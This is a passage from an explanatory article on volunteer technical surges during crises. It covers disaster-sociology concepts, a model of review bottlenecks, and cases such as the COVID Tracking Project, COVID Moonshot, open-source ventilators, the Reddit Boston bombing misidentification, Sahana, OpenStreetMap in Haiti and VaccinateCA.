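# Volunteer and crowdsourced technical surges during crises

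## What a volunteer technical surge is

A volunteer technical surge is a rapid inflow of technically skilled people who work on a crisis, largely unpaid and informally organised. They may be programmers, mapmakers, statisticians or security specialists. Surges usually start because an institution is not doing work that the crisis requires, or is doing it too slowly.

One such surge began in the United States in the first week of March 2020, with three people and two spreadsheets. COVID-19 was spreading, and no full federal count of tests was public. Without that count, the number of cases was hard to interpret, since a low figure could reflect few sick people or few tests. Through February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, had published a regular tally of people tested, which reached 472 on 29 February. It then stopped, explaining that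 states were doing a growing share of the testing and its own numbers would no longer represent the country. On 5 March it resumed publishing a count, but left out tests by state and other laboratories, according to The Atlantic's *The Strongest Evidence Yet That America Is Botching Coronavirus Testing* (2020).

Robinson Meyer and Alexis Madrigal reported that article. On the evening of 4 March they divided the states between them and spent the night searching health-department websites and writing to officials, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. They could verify tests for 1,895 people in the whole country. When the article came out, Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist, wrote to Madrigal that he had been keeping his own spreadsheet. On 7 March, Government Technology reported, the three combined their work and put out a call for volunteers. This became the COVID Tracking Project, though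 its founders did not mean to build an institution. They assumed that the government had the figures and hoped that a little reporting would prod it into publishing them, Madrigal and Meyer wrote a year later in The Atlantic's *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (2021).

### Reserves, contractors and open-source projects

A rostered reserve can look much like a surge, but its members sign up, train and pass checks before a crisis, so its organisers know whom to call and what each person can do. The organisers of a surge meet most of their volunteers during the crisis, and often learn what someone can do only by giving them a task and checking the result.

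Paid contractors also come from outside, but a contract fixes their task, price and deadline, and the client can refuse to pay for bad work. A volunteer who loses interest can stop. The definition includes "largely unpaid" because long efforts can involve both volunteers and contractors. The COVID Tracking Project came to employ up to 30 contractors alongside hundreds of volunteers, according to the guide to its archive, *COVID Tracking Project records* (Duryee and Miller, 2023).

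Ordinary open-source work is harder to separate from a surge. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. Unpaid people who have never met write much of it. But an open-source project can run for years at a pace its regulars choose, and a newcomer may spend months learning how the project works before anyone depends on their work. In a surge, newcomers arrive together and have to work as fast as the crisis requires. Open-source work can also be a surge when the crisis is a flaw in the program itself.

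Humanitarian agencies use a broader term, "volunteer and technical communities", which also covers standing groups that outlive any one disaster. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Disaster Relief 2.0* (2011) studies how such communities and the established relief system worked together after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. In an article that draws on Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines, the United Nations (2016) put collecting, filtering, translating and verifying information first among the jobs these communities can do. Many surges consist largely of this work.

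### Convergence

Sociologists noticed long before the internet that people, information and goods flow towards a disaster whether or not anyone has asked for them. Samuel Prince's study of the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, widely regarded as the first sociological study of a disaster, discusses this inflow. In 1957 Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson gave it perhaps its earliest full treatment, under the name convergence. In *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies*, Kendra and Wachtendorf (2002) describe the 1957 scheme and apply it to New York after the attack on the World Trade Center.

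Fritz and Mathewson distinguished between external convergence on the stricken area from outside and internal convergence towards particular points within it. They listed five kinds of people who converge. Returnees go back to homes or workplaces they had left. The anxious come looking for relatives. Helpers want to be of use, the curious want to see what happened, and exploiters seek personal gain, like the New York vendors who sold memorial merchandise and falsely promised part of the proceeds to victims' funds. Kendra and Wachtendorf added a sixth kind, the supporters who gathered with flags and banners to cheer the emergency workers. A technical surge is made up mostly of helpers, but an open call on the internet reaches the curious and the exploiters just as easily.

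*Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) reports that panic flight is very rare in disasters, contrary to the popular image. It draws on four decades of research, including more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center, a university institute that Quarantelli helped to run. People usually moved towards the damage to help, and the survivors' own efforts typically accounted for over 90 percent of rescues. So there is no shortage of people willing to help in a crisis. But Quarantelli also described limits to what individuals can do. Neighbours can dig someone out of rubble but cannot perform major surgery, and private citizens are not much good at restoring electric power or testing water for pollution.

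Researchers have long disagreed about whether convergence helps on balance. Fritz and Mathewson warned that it could seriously hinder organised relief. Later researchers answered that volunteers may have abilities that official responders lack, may already be near the damage, and may add flexibility when conditions change fast. There was evidence for both views in New York. Kendra and Wachtendorf, drawing on more than 750 hours of field observation, describe doctors, nurses and construction workers who arrived with relevant skills, but also many people who had no skills needed that day and no organisation to vouch for them. Officials had to account for all of them on a site that was also a crime scene, and the identification rules changed almost twice a day during the first week. Responders used the term "rebel food", which appears in the paper's title, for meals that well-wishers carried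 in outside any system.

Starbird's *Crowdwork, Crisis and Convergence* traced digital forms of the same behaviour on social media. Volunteering remotely avoids some of the old problems. The volunteers who edited the map of Haiti in 2010 worked largely remotely, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Tapping the information fire hose* (2011), so they didn't block roads or need beds. But somebody still has to review what each stranger sends in, and remote volunteers don't pass a checkpoint where a guard can ask for a badge.

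### Four types of organised response

Convergence describes who arrives. The groups they join are usually classified with a scheme from *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972), which draws on the Disaster Research Center's studies of more than 100 community disasters. Dynes and his colleagues sorted responding groups by whether their tasks are the ones they perform in normal times and whether their members work in the same relationships to one another as before. Combining the two criteria gives four types, and they give an example of each.

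| Type | Tasks | Relationships | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Regular | Old | City firefighters put out fires after an earthquake |
| Expanding | Regular | New | Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane, under the local chapter's permanent officials |
| Extending | New | Old | A construction company digs through debris after a tornado with its own workers and machines |
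| Emergent | New | New | A city manager, a civil defence director, a highway patrol representative and an army engineer form an ad hoc group to coordinate the response to a flood |

The scheme also fits technical work fairly well. The CDC was an established organisation when it counted tests, because its epidemiologists normally do that job. The Dutch Red Cross comes close to the expanding type with Ready2Help, an online platform it uses to manage citizens who want to help. However, Schmidt, Wolbers and colleagues (2017), in *Are you Ready2Help?*, argue that such platforms let an organisation cross the boundaries between types. After Typhoon Haiyan, a technology community in Cebu City launched a website, #BangonPH, to gather news from badly damaged regions. The community looks like an extending group because it already existed and took on an unfamiliar job.

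An emergent group is one that did not exist before the crisis and takes on tasks new to its members. *Working & Sustaining the Virtual “Disaster Desk”* describes a clear example from after the Haiti earthquake, when people around the world who had each been trying to help alone found one another through social media and began to work together. A few of them later divided the labour formally and then incorporated as a non-profit, at which point the group was hardly emergent any more.

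People often confuse a surge with an emergent group. A surge is the inflow of people, while an emergent group is one of the four types of organisation that they join or create. An open-source project that takes in fifty strangers to help repair a flaw keeps its regular task and acquires new relationships, so it is the same type as the Red Cross shelter. The difference matters in practice because the project already has rules and someone in charge, whereas an emergent group has to decide all at once what it is responsible for, which tasks follow from that, who will do them and with what resources.

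Dynes and colleagues also found a usual order of arrival. Established organisations respond first, then expanding ones, then most of the extending ones. The more important emergent groups tend to come last, because they form to do whatever the others have left undone. A typical example is listing missing persons, which Quarantelli observed is no agency's normal job, though somebody has to do it in a major disaster. The origins of the COVID Tracking Project fit this account well. However, the project grew to hundreds of people and published daily for a year, whereas the 1972 research found that emergent groups are usually small and short-lived. The Disaster Research Center was studying people who had to be physically present in one American community. Joining a group online takes almost no effort, so the finding about size probably does not hold there.

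Dynes and colleagues' doubts about borrowing people from elsewhere need a similar adjustment. They thought outsiders were seldom much use, because newcomers must fit into a local organisation they do not know. They made an exception for some utility workers and hospital staff, whose jobs are much alike everywhere. A lot of technical work is like this too, since a spreadsheet works the same way in Oregon as in Port-au-Prince. But an outsider still has to learn what a particular health department means by "a test". Dynes and colleagues also report that even a few fire departments, which are established organisations, got into difficulty when they gathered large numbers of untrained volunteers for jobs other than fighting fires.

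### Software and security terms

Some surges respond to software flaws or take part in attacks on networks. In an open-source project, anyone may propose a change, but only a maintainer, who is often unpaid, can accept it and release new versions. Popular programs can depend on very few maintainers.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. A patch is a change that fixes it. Publishing a patch protects only the users who install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out where the flaw was. The person who finds a vulnerability and the software's maintainers therefore often agree on an embargo, a period in which only those preparing the patch know of the problem. When the embargo ends, they publish the patch, and users hurry to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. An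 embargo is hard to combine with an open call for volunteers, since each extra helper might speed up the repair but could also leak the flaw.

In a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, the attackers flood a website or network with traffic so that its users cannot reach it. The traffic comes from many computers at once, which makes it hard to block by cutting off the source. The attack needs no vulnerability, and nobody breaks in or steals anything. Volunteers can join by running a program that someone else wrote, so people with very little skill can take part in this form of cyber conflict.

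### Four questions and the main cases

Dynes and colleagues distinguished a group's tasks, which are what it ought to do to meet its responsibility, from its activities, which are what an observer sees it doing. A great deal of activity in a disaster can achieve nothing. The distinction is useful for judging volunteer technical surges, whose organisers like to quote counts of volunteers, chat messages or lines of code, all of which measure activity.

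Answering four questions comes closer to showing what a surge achieved. How quickly did it produce something usable? How accurate was the result? How well did the volunteers coordinate with one another and with the institution that needed their work? How safe was the effort for the volunteers, the people whose data they handled and the systems they touched?

Accuracy can come at the expense of speed. Dynes and colleagues thought it far more important in a disaster to obtain valid information than to act immediately. That seems right as a rule for planners, but it doesn't fit every case. A perfectly checked count of COVID tests that appears a month late is little help to anyone deciding whether to close a school. How much accuracy to trade for speed depends on what people will do with the result and whether they can correct a mistake afterwards.

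The main cases, by date:

- December 2004: Sahana, disaster-management software that volunteers in Sri Lanka began writing after the Indian Ocean tsunami.
- January 2010: the mapping of Haiti on OpenStreetMap, a world map that anyone can edit, after the earthquake.
- March 2020: the COVID Tracking Project, a daily count of tests and outcomes in the United States.
- March 2020: #WirVsVirus, a weekend event in Germany at which volunteers built prototypes of tools for the pandemic.
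- April 2020: the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a common collection of forecasts from many independent teams.
- February 2022: the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer cyber force that a Ukrainian minister called for after Russia's full-scale invasion.
- 2024 to 2026: cURL, an open-source program for transferring data, whose maintainers had to sort through AI-written reports of vulnerabilities.
- October 2026: the PHP emergency, a rush to repair flaws in a programming language that runs much of the web.

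## Choosing work that volunteers can do

Whoever starts a surge has to decide what to ask people to do, usually before knowing who will turn up. Five tests help to show beforehand whether a task suits volunteers:

1. The work splits into pieces that people can do independently.
2. Checking a result costs less than producing it.
3. The inputs are public.
4. Someone can undo an error.
5. Nobody needs a licence or official authority to use the result.

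The COVID Tracking Project's daily count did well on all five, which few tasks do. Each state was a separate piece of work, and a second person could check a figure by opening the same public web page. The project could correct a wrong number later, and readers needed no permission to use the total.

### Why each test matters

The tests on splitting and checking draw on *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (Benkler, 2002). Benkler wanted to explain how thousands of people could write software together without a boss to assign the work or a price to reward it. He argued that this kind of production is limited by how far a project divides into parts that people can make separately, how small those parts are, and how much work it takes to check and combine them, rather than by the project's total size or complexity. More people will take on a part when the smallest useful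 part is smaller. For example, tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars in five-minute sittings, doing work that normally fell to full-time researchers with doctorates.

Keeping tasks independent matters even more in a surge, because volunteers who have just met coordinate badly and some of them will drop out. If someone abandons an independent task, another volunteer can redo it, and nobody else's work is held up in the meantime.

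Quick checking matters because the organisers don't know most of the contributors. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, the few people the organisers trust might as well do it themselves. The time a check takes can also depend on the kind of error. Suppose volunteers search 10,000 aerial photographs for collapsed bridges. Confirming a reported collapse takes seconds, but checking for missed ones means looking through all the photographs again.

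Volunteers whom the organisers don't know can start within minutes if the work uses only public inputs, and anyone else can repeat what they did. Work that needs private inputs, such as patient records or an AI company's unreleased model, can't start until the organisers establish who each volunteer is, which takes up the days a surge is supposed to save.

How much accuracy a group can give up for speed depends largely on whether it can undo its errors. If it can, it can release a rough version early. But many errors can be undone only until somebody acts on them. A mapper can redraw a misplaced road in a minute, but the correction doesn't help an ambulance crew that has already followed the old map.

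The test about licences covers what happens after the volunteers finish. A correct result can go unused because the law reserves the next step for a certified manufacturer, a doctor or a court, and extra volunteers rarely speed up that step.

### The review bottleneck

A simple model shows how much the cost of checking matters. Let *s* be the number of submissions that arrive each day, *h* the hours that reviewers can give, *t* the hours that one review takes, and *q* the share of submissions that are sound. Reviewers can get through *h/t* submissions a day, but no more than arrive. So:

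accepted output per day = *q* × min(*s*, *h/t*)

In a hypothetical effort, 200 volunteers each make five submissions a day, half of them sound. The reviewers have 36 hours a day between them and need ten minutes per review, so they review 216 of the 1,000 submissions and accept 108. The other 784 remain unreviewed, and the backlog grows by the same number the next day.

| Change | Submissions | Reviews possible | Accepted |
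|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 216 | 108 |
| 200 more contributors join | 2,000 | 216 | 108 |
| 20 contributors review for 3 hours each instead | 900 | 576 | 288 |
| 34 contributors do so | 830 | 828 | 414 |
| 1,000 worthless submissions arrive on top of the first 1,000 | 2,000 | 216 | 54 |

Doubling the number of contributors does not raise output. Moving a tenth of the existing contributors to reviewing raises it from 108 to 288, and the gains continue until about 34 people have moved, when reviewing catches up with submissions. In the last row, the share of submissions that are sound falls to a quarter, so reviewers who take submissions as they come spend half their time on unsound ones. Extra contributors can therefore make things worse, as cURL's maintainers found when they received large numbers of AI-written reports.

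Organisers can also reduce *t* and raise *q*. A form that requires a link to the source might cut a review from ten minutes to five, which would double the figure in the first row from 108 to 216. An automatic filter that removed enough bad submissions so that three quarters of the remainder were sound would instead raise it from 108 to 162.

In the model, new reviewers are as fast as experienced ones and never wrong, which is optimistic. Mistakes are a bigger concern than speed. If the 20 newcomers took twice as long over each review, output would still reach 198. But at full speed they would see about 180 unsound submissions a day, and if they passed one in ten, 18 errors a day would enter the accepted work. That may be acceptable for a map or a spreadsheet, given the 180 additional accepted results, but it would be unacceptable for medical devices.

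Benkler reached a similar conclusion without calculations. He argued that checking must either take little effort or be split into pieces that contributors can share. His examples range from a hierarchy of trusted reviewers, as in Linux, to averaging many people's answers to the same question, as the crater project did.

### Drug designs: COVID Moonshot

In early 2020 researchers tested which fragments, or very small molecules, would stick to the coronavirus's main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. They soaked each of 1,495 crystals of the enzyme in a fragment and found 78 hits. The fragments were far too weak to be drugs, but several of them overlapped in the enzyme's active site, so a chemist could try to design one larger molecule that combined them. On 18 March the team launched COVID Moonshot, asking anyone to submit such designs on condition that every design and test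 result went straight into the public domain.

*Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* (Boby, Fearon and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) describes a project that received more than 2,000 compound designs in the first week and more than 18,000 in total. The project made more than 2,400 compounds, roughly one for every seven or eight designs, and took more than 10,000 measurements of their effects.

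The task could be divided completely among volunteers, it used public inputs, and a bad design on a server harmed nobody. But checking a design took far more work than sketching it, because finding out whether a molecule works means making it and testing it in a laboratory. The organisers therefore added easier checks before the laboratory stage. Software estimated how hard each design would be to make, and Folding@home, a network of hundreds of thousands of volunteers who lend their computers to science, calculated how tightly each would bind to the enzyme. Experienced medicinal chemists then chose which designs to make, and Enamine, a contract laboratory company, synthesised them. In the model's terms, these filters raised *q* among the designs that reached the laboratory.

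Volunteers contributed useful designs, but it is unclear whether the professionals would have done as well alone. Boby and colleagues found no obvious difference in potency between early designs from the core group and those from outsiders, and the outsiders' designs were no harder to make. Several compounds on the path to the final lead came from the community. One merged five fragments and halved the enzyme's activity at a concentration of 23.7 micromolar, and a later one needed only 0.36 micromolar. They call this evidence anecdotal, and no second team attempted the same job without a crowd. Outside submissions dwindled once the work turned from finding molecules to refining them, when the chemists had to balance many properties of one compound at once.

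In the same test on cultured cells, the lead compound blocked the virus at a lower concentration than nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the approved drug Paxlovid. But the body cleared it too quickly, and it would probably have needed a second drug to keep its level up. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) took over development and picked an improved version, DNDI-6510, in 2022. In a November 2023 Fierce Biotech interview, *'The power of open innovation for drug discovery'*, the team said it expected to begin human trials in 2025. Animal tests ended that plan because the compound caused the animals' bodies to break it down faster and faster, according to *Open-science discovery of DNDI-6510, a compound that addresses genotoxic and metabolic liabilities*.

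A backup, ASAP-0017445, has done better. DNDi nominated it as a pre-clinical candidate in September 2025 and appealed for donors to pay for clinical development. DNDi reported that by March 2026 the compound had come through a first phase of toxicology studies but still needed further toxicology work and manufacture to proper standards. So six years after the call for designs, no Moonshot compound had reached human trials. But the Japanese company Shionogi used Moonshot's crystal structures in finding its own drug, ensitrelvir, which is now approved in Japan and Singapore.

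Moonshot's volunteers were well suited to proposing molecules that bind to its target enzyme, but not to producing a medicine, which consists mostly of animal studies, trials and regulated manufacture. The project therefore looks like a success or a disappointment depending on which task it is judged by.

### Open-source ventilators

Also in March 2020, forecasts suggested that the United States might need a million ventilators, six times as many as its hospitals had. Engineers around the world began designing their own. Harris's *The Great Ventilator Rush*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, cites a tally of 116 open-source efforts, and Fraunhofer IPK's *Effectiveness of open-source hardware in times of a pandemic* worked from a list of 137. Some of the best-known teams were companies and laboratories, such as the rocket firm Virgin Orbit, that assigned their own staff to this unfamiliar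 work, so not all of it was voluntary.

The first prototypes took far less work to build than to check. In 12 hours, a team of automotive engineers in Cleveland had a plywood prototype running, a motorised device for squeezing the rubber bag that medics use to ventilate patients by hand. Refining it, testing it and preparing an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, took 21 days. The application from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for a different design ran to 505 pages.

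By mid-May the FDA had authorised six new ventilators for emergency use, and only where standard machines were unavailable. Harris found that US hospitals had used none of them as of early June. The Cleveland team had built 36 and Virgin Orbit about 200. Some designs were still intended for use in other countries. A South African manufacturer, for example, was to make at least 1,000 machines for the African Union. Make's *The Pandemic-inspired Case for an Open-Source Medical Hardware Ecosystem*, written by people involved in the movement, estimated that six to ten of more than 100 teams were near deployment after six to nine months. The number of patients the machines ever treated is unclear, but it was plainly small compared with the number of designs.

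Certification stopped many of the open-source ventilator projects. Kazlovich, Mishra and colleagues (2022) explain in *Open ventilator evaluation framework* that approval usually takes two to five years and covers the factory and its procedures as well as the device. The open-source teams often had good engineers and doctors but nobody who understood medical regulation. Many ignored the rules until late and then had to redo work. *A review of open source ventilators for COVID-19 and future pandemics*, from April 2020, had already found that the tested designs lacked complete documentation and the well-documented ones had barely been tested. *PVP1—The People's Ventilator Project* recounts that two of the projects that won early authorisation, from the University of Minnesota and a group in Milan, did so by having established companies serve as the official manufacturer.

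The other obstacle was supply. The pandemic had disrupted the trade in components, so Virgin Orbit built its machine around the windscreen-wiper motor of a Toyota Camry. The expected shortage in the United States then eased as social distancing slowed the virus, hospitals lent one another spare machines, and conventional manufacturers increased production. The medical-device company Medtronic temporarily licensed one of its existing designs to anyone, and a single Canadian partnership that built ventilators from proven designs had delivered nearly 6,000 by mid-November, according to Kazlovich and colleagues. Building proven designs seems a much better use of spare engineering capacity than developing a hundred new ones.

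Regulators were only partly to blame. Richard Branson, a professor of surgery whom Harris interviewed, objected to the machines themselves. COVID-19 leaves stiff patches of lung beside healthy ones, and a crude machine that squeezes a breathing bag can push too little air into the stiff patches and enough to damage the healthy ones. Most of the improvised machines also could not let patients breathe on their own, so hospitals would have had to sedate patients heavily, and New York had run short of sedatives. A simpler machine needs a more skilled operator, and Kazlovich and colleagues judge that the shortage of trained staff was as serious as the shortage of ventilators.

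### The search for the Boston Marathon bombers

On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Users of Reddit, a discussion website, set up a forum to search photographs of the crowd for the bombers. The work was easy to divide among volunteers, and many of the photographs were public. On 18 April the FBI released pictures of its two suspects, partly to stop the accusations amateurs were making. Reddit users' searches had turned up neither man, according to New Statesman (2013).

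The pictures set off a new search, and within an hour, according to Santa Clara University, people on social media had falsely identified one of the suspects as Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student. Tripathi had been missing since mid-March, and his family had been asking for help online. The only evidence against him was that he resembled the suspect. IBTimes UK's *Boston Marathon Bombings* reported that Reddit users also accused at least one other innocent man.

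Resemblance is weak evidence when a crowd goes looking for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a million young men could be the person in a blurred photograph, and one in 10,000 looks enough like him to convince a stranger. That makes about 100 convincing matches, of whom 99 are innocent. A larger crowd would find more of these men but would be no better at identifying the right one. Reddit users, unlike police, cannot obtain the alibis, phone records or fingerprints needed to do that.

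Reddit's general manager told Adweek (*Reddit's Role Scrutinized in Boston Bombing Investigation*) that moderators did delete Tripathi's name, but by then it was spreading on Twitter and in the news media. The work failed the reversibility test because the moderators could remove the claim only from Reddit. The family received hate messages. The following week, the authorities identified a body from the water in Providence, Rhode Island, as Tripathi's. Police told The Christian Science Monitor (*Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing*) that it had been there for "some time". Reddit's apology could not undo what the family had been through.

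Some users had also passed their suspicions to the police. A private tip is a much safer use of the same work than a public accusation, because a detective can check it and discard it without the person's neighbours hearing the name. Checking tips still takes detectives' time, and thousands of bad ones would create another review bottleneck.

### When the tests disagree

| Task | Splits up | Cheap to check | Public inputs | Reversible | No licence needed |
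|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting COVID tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Designing molecules | Yes | Only with filters | Yes | Yes | For the data, yes; for a medicine, no |
| Building ventilators | Poorly | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Publicly naming a bomber | Yes | No | Mostly | No | None to publish a name |

Counting how many tests a task passes is a poor way to decide whether volunteers should do it. The Boston search did well on the tests of how easily a crowd can join in, and that ease made the harm larger. Molecule design failed the test on checking costs but was still worth doing.

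Volunteers should first consider whether a mistake could be undone. If a wrong result could do lasting harm, they should give it privately to someone who can check it before anyone acts on it, or choose another task. Licensing helps in such cases. It kept volunteers' ventilators out of hospitals, including ones that would have injured patients, whereas no similar check applied to Reddit posts before the public saw them.

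Doing nothing may also be irreversible. A patient who will die without a ventilator is better off with a poor one, and the FDA accepted this in its emergency rule, which allowed the new machines where no standard ones were available. So using a new machine has to be compared with what would happen without it. But a clinician or regulator who has to answer for the decision should make that judgement, and a volunteer who has spent three weeks building the machine is badly placed to make it.

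The licence test is next, and it mostly affects what the volunteers should promise to deliver. Organisers need to find out on the first day who can legally use the result and whether that body wants it. If no such partner exists, they can aim for a result from an earlier stage of the process, as Moonshot did with its open data, or have volunteers work for a manufacturer that already has approval.

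When contributions take a lot of work to check, organisers have a reason to admit fewer contributors or train more reviewers, but only sometimes a reason to give up. They can leave until last the questions of whether the work can be split and whether its inputs are public, because they can often change both. They can cut a large job into smaller ones, or ask the owner of a private dataset to release a version with the names removed.

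## Getting a first product out within days

Volunteer efforts that start quickly tend to begin the same way. Someone finds work that nobody is doing and publishes a small piece of it. The founders then recruit people they know, settle on a format for contributions, and get the results to whoever can use them. These steps overlap, and a group can go through most of them in a single night.

Sahana, the Sri Lankan disaster-management software, took weeks to produce. Volunteers began improving OpenStreetMap's map of Haiti within hours of the 2010 earthquake. Mission 4636 translated text messages that Haitians sent after the earthquake and identified their locations. VaccinateCA told Californians in early 2021 where they could get a COVID-19 vaccine. Most accounts of all four projects come from people who took part, so their claims about impact warrant more caution than the dates they give.

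### Finding the gap

After the tsunami, the Sri Lankan government set up a Centre for National Operations to coordinate relief. Requests immediately overwhelmed it, and it lacked even a simple system for organising them, according to Free Software Magazine's *Disaster relief and free software*. Within days Sanjiva Weerawarana, a free-software advocate, brought developers together to write that software.

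Relief workers in Haiti lacked a usable street map. The crisis-mapping blog iRevolutions recounts that Google's map of central Port-au-Prince was too incomplete. Munro (2010) reported that Haiti's emergency services had also failed, but most text messages were still getting through.

McClurg (2021) spoke to a man in California who had tried his doctor, his pharmacist and the state's public-health website without finding anywhere to get vaccinated. Yet in mid-January 2021 the state told the federal government that it had administered only 27 percent of the doses delivered to it, ranking it 49th in the country. Patrick McKenzie, an American software engineer living in Tokyo, suggested on Twitter that someone build a website to help people find the vaccine, and offered to pay for the servers. He became chief executive of the resulting group, VaccinateCA, and later told its history in *The story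 of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022).

The volunteers did not know at first whether outsiders could find out which pharmacies had doses. McKenzie called a Walgreens in San Francisco and asked, without saying who he was, whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine there. The pharmacist had none, but answered readily and told him to try again in two weeks. The call showed that anyone with a telephone could get this information, and the group started calling the other pharmacies on its list.

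Founders should also find out why a gap exists, because an official body may be about to fill it or may have a good reason to leave it open. McKenzie gives several reasons why no government was making these calls. Federal, state and county authorities each handled part of the supply, and none could see all of it. They hoped to fix this by linking their computer systems, but that proved slow. Union rules were one obstacle to using volunteers, though McKenzie points out that they do not explain why no government hired a call centre. The federal government collected stock figures from pharmacy chains but had agreed to keep some of them off its public website, because chains feared bad publicity or harassment of their staff.

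McKenzie is hardly a neutral source, since his essay also fiercely attacks how California rationed the vaccine. The state had commissioned its own website, My Turn, from the consultancy Accenture. It opened in late January, and by April about a quarter of new daily appointments came through it. But it could not show which appointments were available until early March, so for about seven weeks the volunteers were not duplicating it.

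### Publishing something small

Like the COVID Tracking Project, VaccinateCA began with a spreadsheet and a night's work. About 70 people helped, around ten as coordinators. They compiled lists of health-care providers and built a web page that displayed the spreadsheet. The next day, 14 January, volunteers made about 125 calls and found 24 places with vaccine, posting each immediately.

A good first product is often a list in which each entry is useful on its own. The 24 sites were a tiny share of California's roughly 6,000 pharmacies, but a patient needs only one correct entry nearby. Other products are much less useful when incomplete. A national total of tests is wrong if half the states are missing, and a family that searches a nearly empty register of survivors learns nothing when a name does not come up.

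A public-health official warned the group that it would be very bad if elderly people or front-line workers travelled to a site and were turned away because the website was wrong, and that a map would not help people without smartphones. McKenzie answered that the first objection was an argument against publishing a wrong map, and that the group should still help the people it could reach. Five days later the official wrote back, impressed, and offered to help. The worry about errors was still fair, and the website partly addressed it by showing how recent each report was.

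OpenStreetMap was already a public map, so its volunteers didn't have to launch one. They started work on Haiti a few hours after the earthquake of 12 January 2010, according to Resilience's *Commoning in Times of Disaster* (2016). The first call for help, which the Open Knowledge Foundation passed on, asked people to trace existing Yahoo satellite images and collect other available data. Tracing means drawing over the roads and buildings in an image on screen and labelling them. Images taken after the earthquake became available within 48 hours, and volunteers could then mark collapsed buildings, blocked roads and the camps where survivors had gathered. Satellite companies released these images under open licences, according to the World Bank's *4 Years On, Looking Back at OpenStreetMap Response to the Haiti Earthquake*.

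Mission 4636 took 48 hours from idea to launch. In *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response*, Meier and Munro gave most of the credit for building its translation platform to Brian Herbert of Ushahidi, a non-profit whose software places reports on a map. Munro later corrected this, explaining that Herbert had extended a missing-persons website that another developer, Tim Schwartz, had put up just after the earthquake.

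Sahana's volunteers took on a larger job. de Silva, Weerawarna and Weeratunga (2007), in *Humanitarian IT with Open Source*, describe six linked databases:

- relief organisations and the areas each one covered
- requests for support and offers of it
- camps and other temporary shelters
- missing, displaced and dead people, and orphans
- pledges of aid and where it went
- key contacts

According to one article, more than 40 people built Sahana in two to three weeks. *Humanitarian FOSS*, a set of slides by the project's lead developer, de Silva, instead gives more than 80 volunteers and three to four weeks. The relief centre used Sahana officially, and the system recorded more than 26,000 families according to the slides, or more than 32,000 according to the article.

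In their haste, volunteers wrote parts of Sahana with different sets of tools, which made the software hard to extend or reuse. de Silva and colleagues concluded that the loose "bazaar" style of open-source development was not the best for urgent requirements. They recommended a dedicated core team with a strict process for releasing new versions.

### Recruiting through existing networks

The first few people to join VaccinateCA messaged their friends and colleagues after dinner, and those contacts made up most of its first 70 helpers. The group kept recruiting through personal contacts at first, partly because it worried about sabotage. As a result, most of the early callers were technology professionals, who were comfortable questioning a pharmacist but soon tired of it. By the second week, the volunteers were struggling to make a few hundred calls a day. McKenzie persuaded a company to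 lend him a call centre in Guadalajara, Mexico, and its first five agents raised the total to more than 500 a day.

Estimates of how many people mapped Haiti vary. The World Bank counts more than 450 volunteers from an estimated 29 countries. Anderson-Tarver's *Crisis Mapping the 2010 Earthquake in OpenStreetMap Haiti* puts the number living outside Haiti at about 503, and Trajectory Magazine's *Defeating Disaster* reports about 640 mappers and 1.4 million edits in some 25 days. Trajectory's figures average nearly 2,200 edits per mapper, but the edits were unevenly distributed. According to Munro, existing OpenStreetMap users made about 90 percent of them, and a handful of people made more than half.

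Mission 4636 needed speakers of Haitian Creole, but no large social network let its members list their languages at the time. The organisers found the first few through personal contacts, then posted in Facebook groups for Haitians abroad so fast that Facebook's systems were liable to treat them as spammers. Munro reached the company's engineers through a mutual acquaintance, and they lifted the restriction within five hours. About 2,000 Creole and French speakers eventually took part. Everyone still doing large amounts of work from the fourth week on had joined in the first week. A later public campaign recruited nobody who stayed more than a few hours, though by then many potential volunteers were exhausted from other relief work.

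### Settling a format

Once dozens of people contribute, they have to record the same things in the same way. Mission 4636 gave each volunteer a web form showing one text message, with boxes for a translation, a category and notes. Volunteers clicked on a map to fill in the coordinates. The US military, which became the main user, told the organisers which reports it could act on, such as requests for water, urgent medical cases and unaccompanied children.

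Even a simple form can mislead people. One category, "Response", was for reports that help had already arrived, such as an agency handing out food, but many volunteers chose it for messages asking for food. The instructions had not made the difference clear. The mistake was easy to spot afterwards because so many people had made it.

VaccinateCA's callers worked from a telephone script. They first asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine at that pharmacy. If so, they asked how to make an appointment, and if not, when the pharmacy expected doses. The script became much more detailed when the paid call centre joined, because its agents had less experience talking to pharmacists than the volunteers did. The group also needed a code for places that would never have the vaccine, such as several hospitals that turned out to treat only horses, so that nobody called them again.

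OpenStreetMap had settled its format years before the earthquake, so others could build on the data immediately. By 18 January, the German company Geofabrik was converting the Haiti map into files for Garmin satellite-navigation devices, with updates every five minutes (Ramm, 2010, *Haiti Maps and Data*). However, ItoWorld's *Mapping the Crisis* (2010) acknowledged on 20 January that mappers needed a tool to show where edits were happening and where more effort should go. ItoWorld's own tool took 48 hours to update, which was too slow.

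### Reaching the people who could use it

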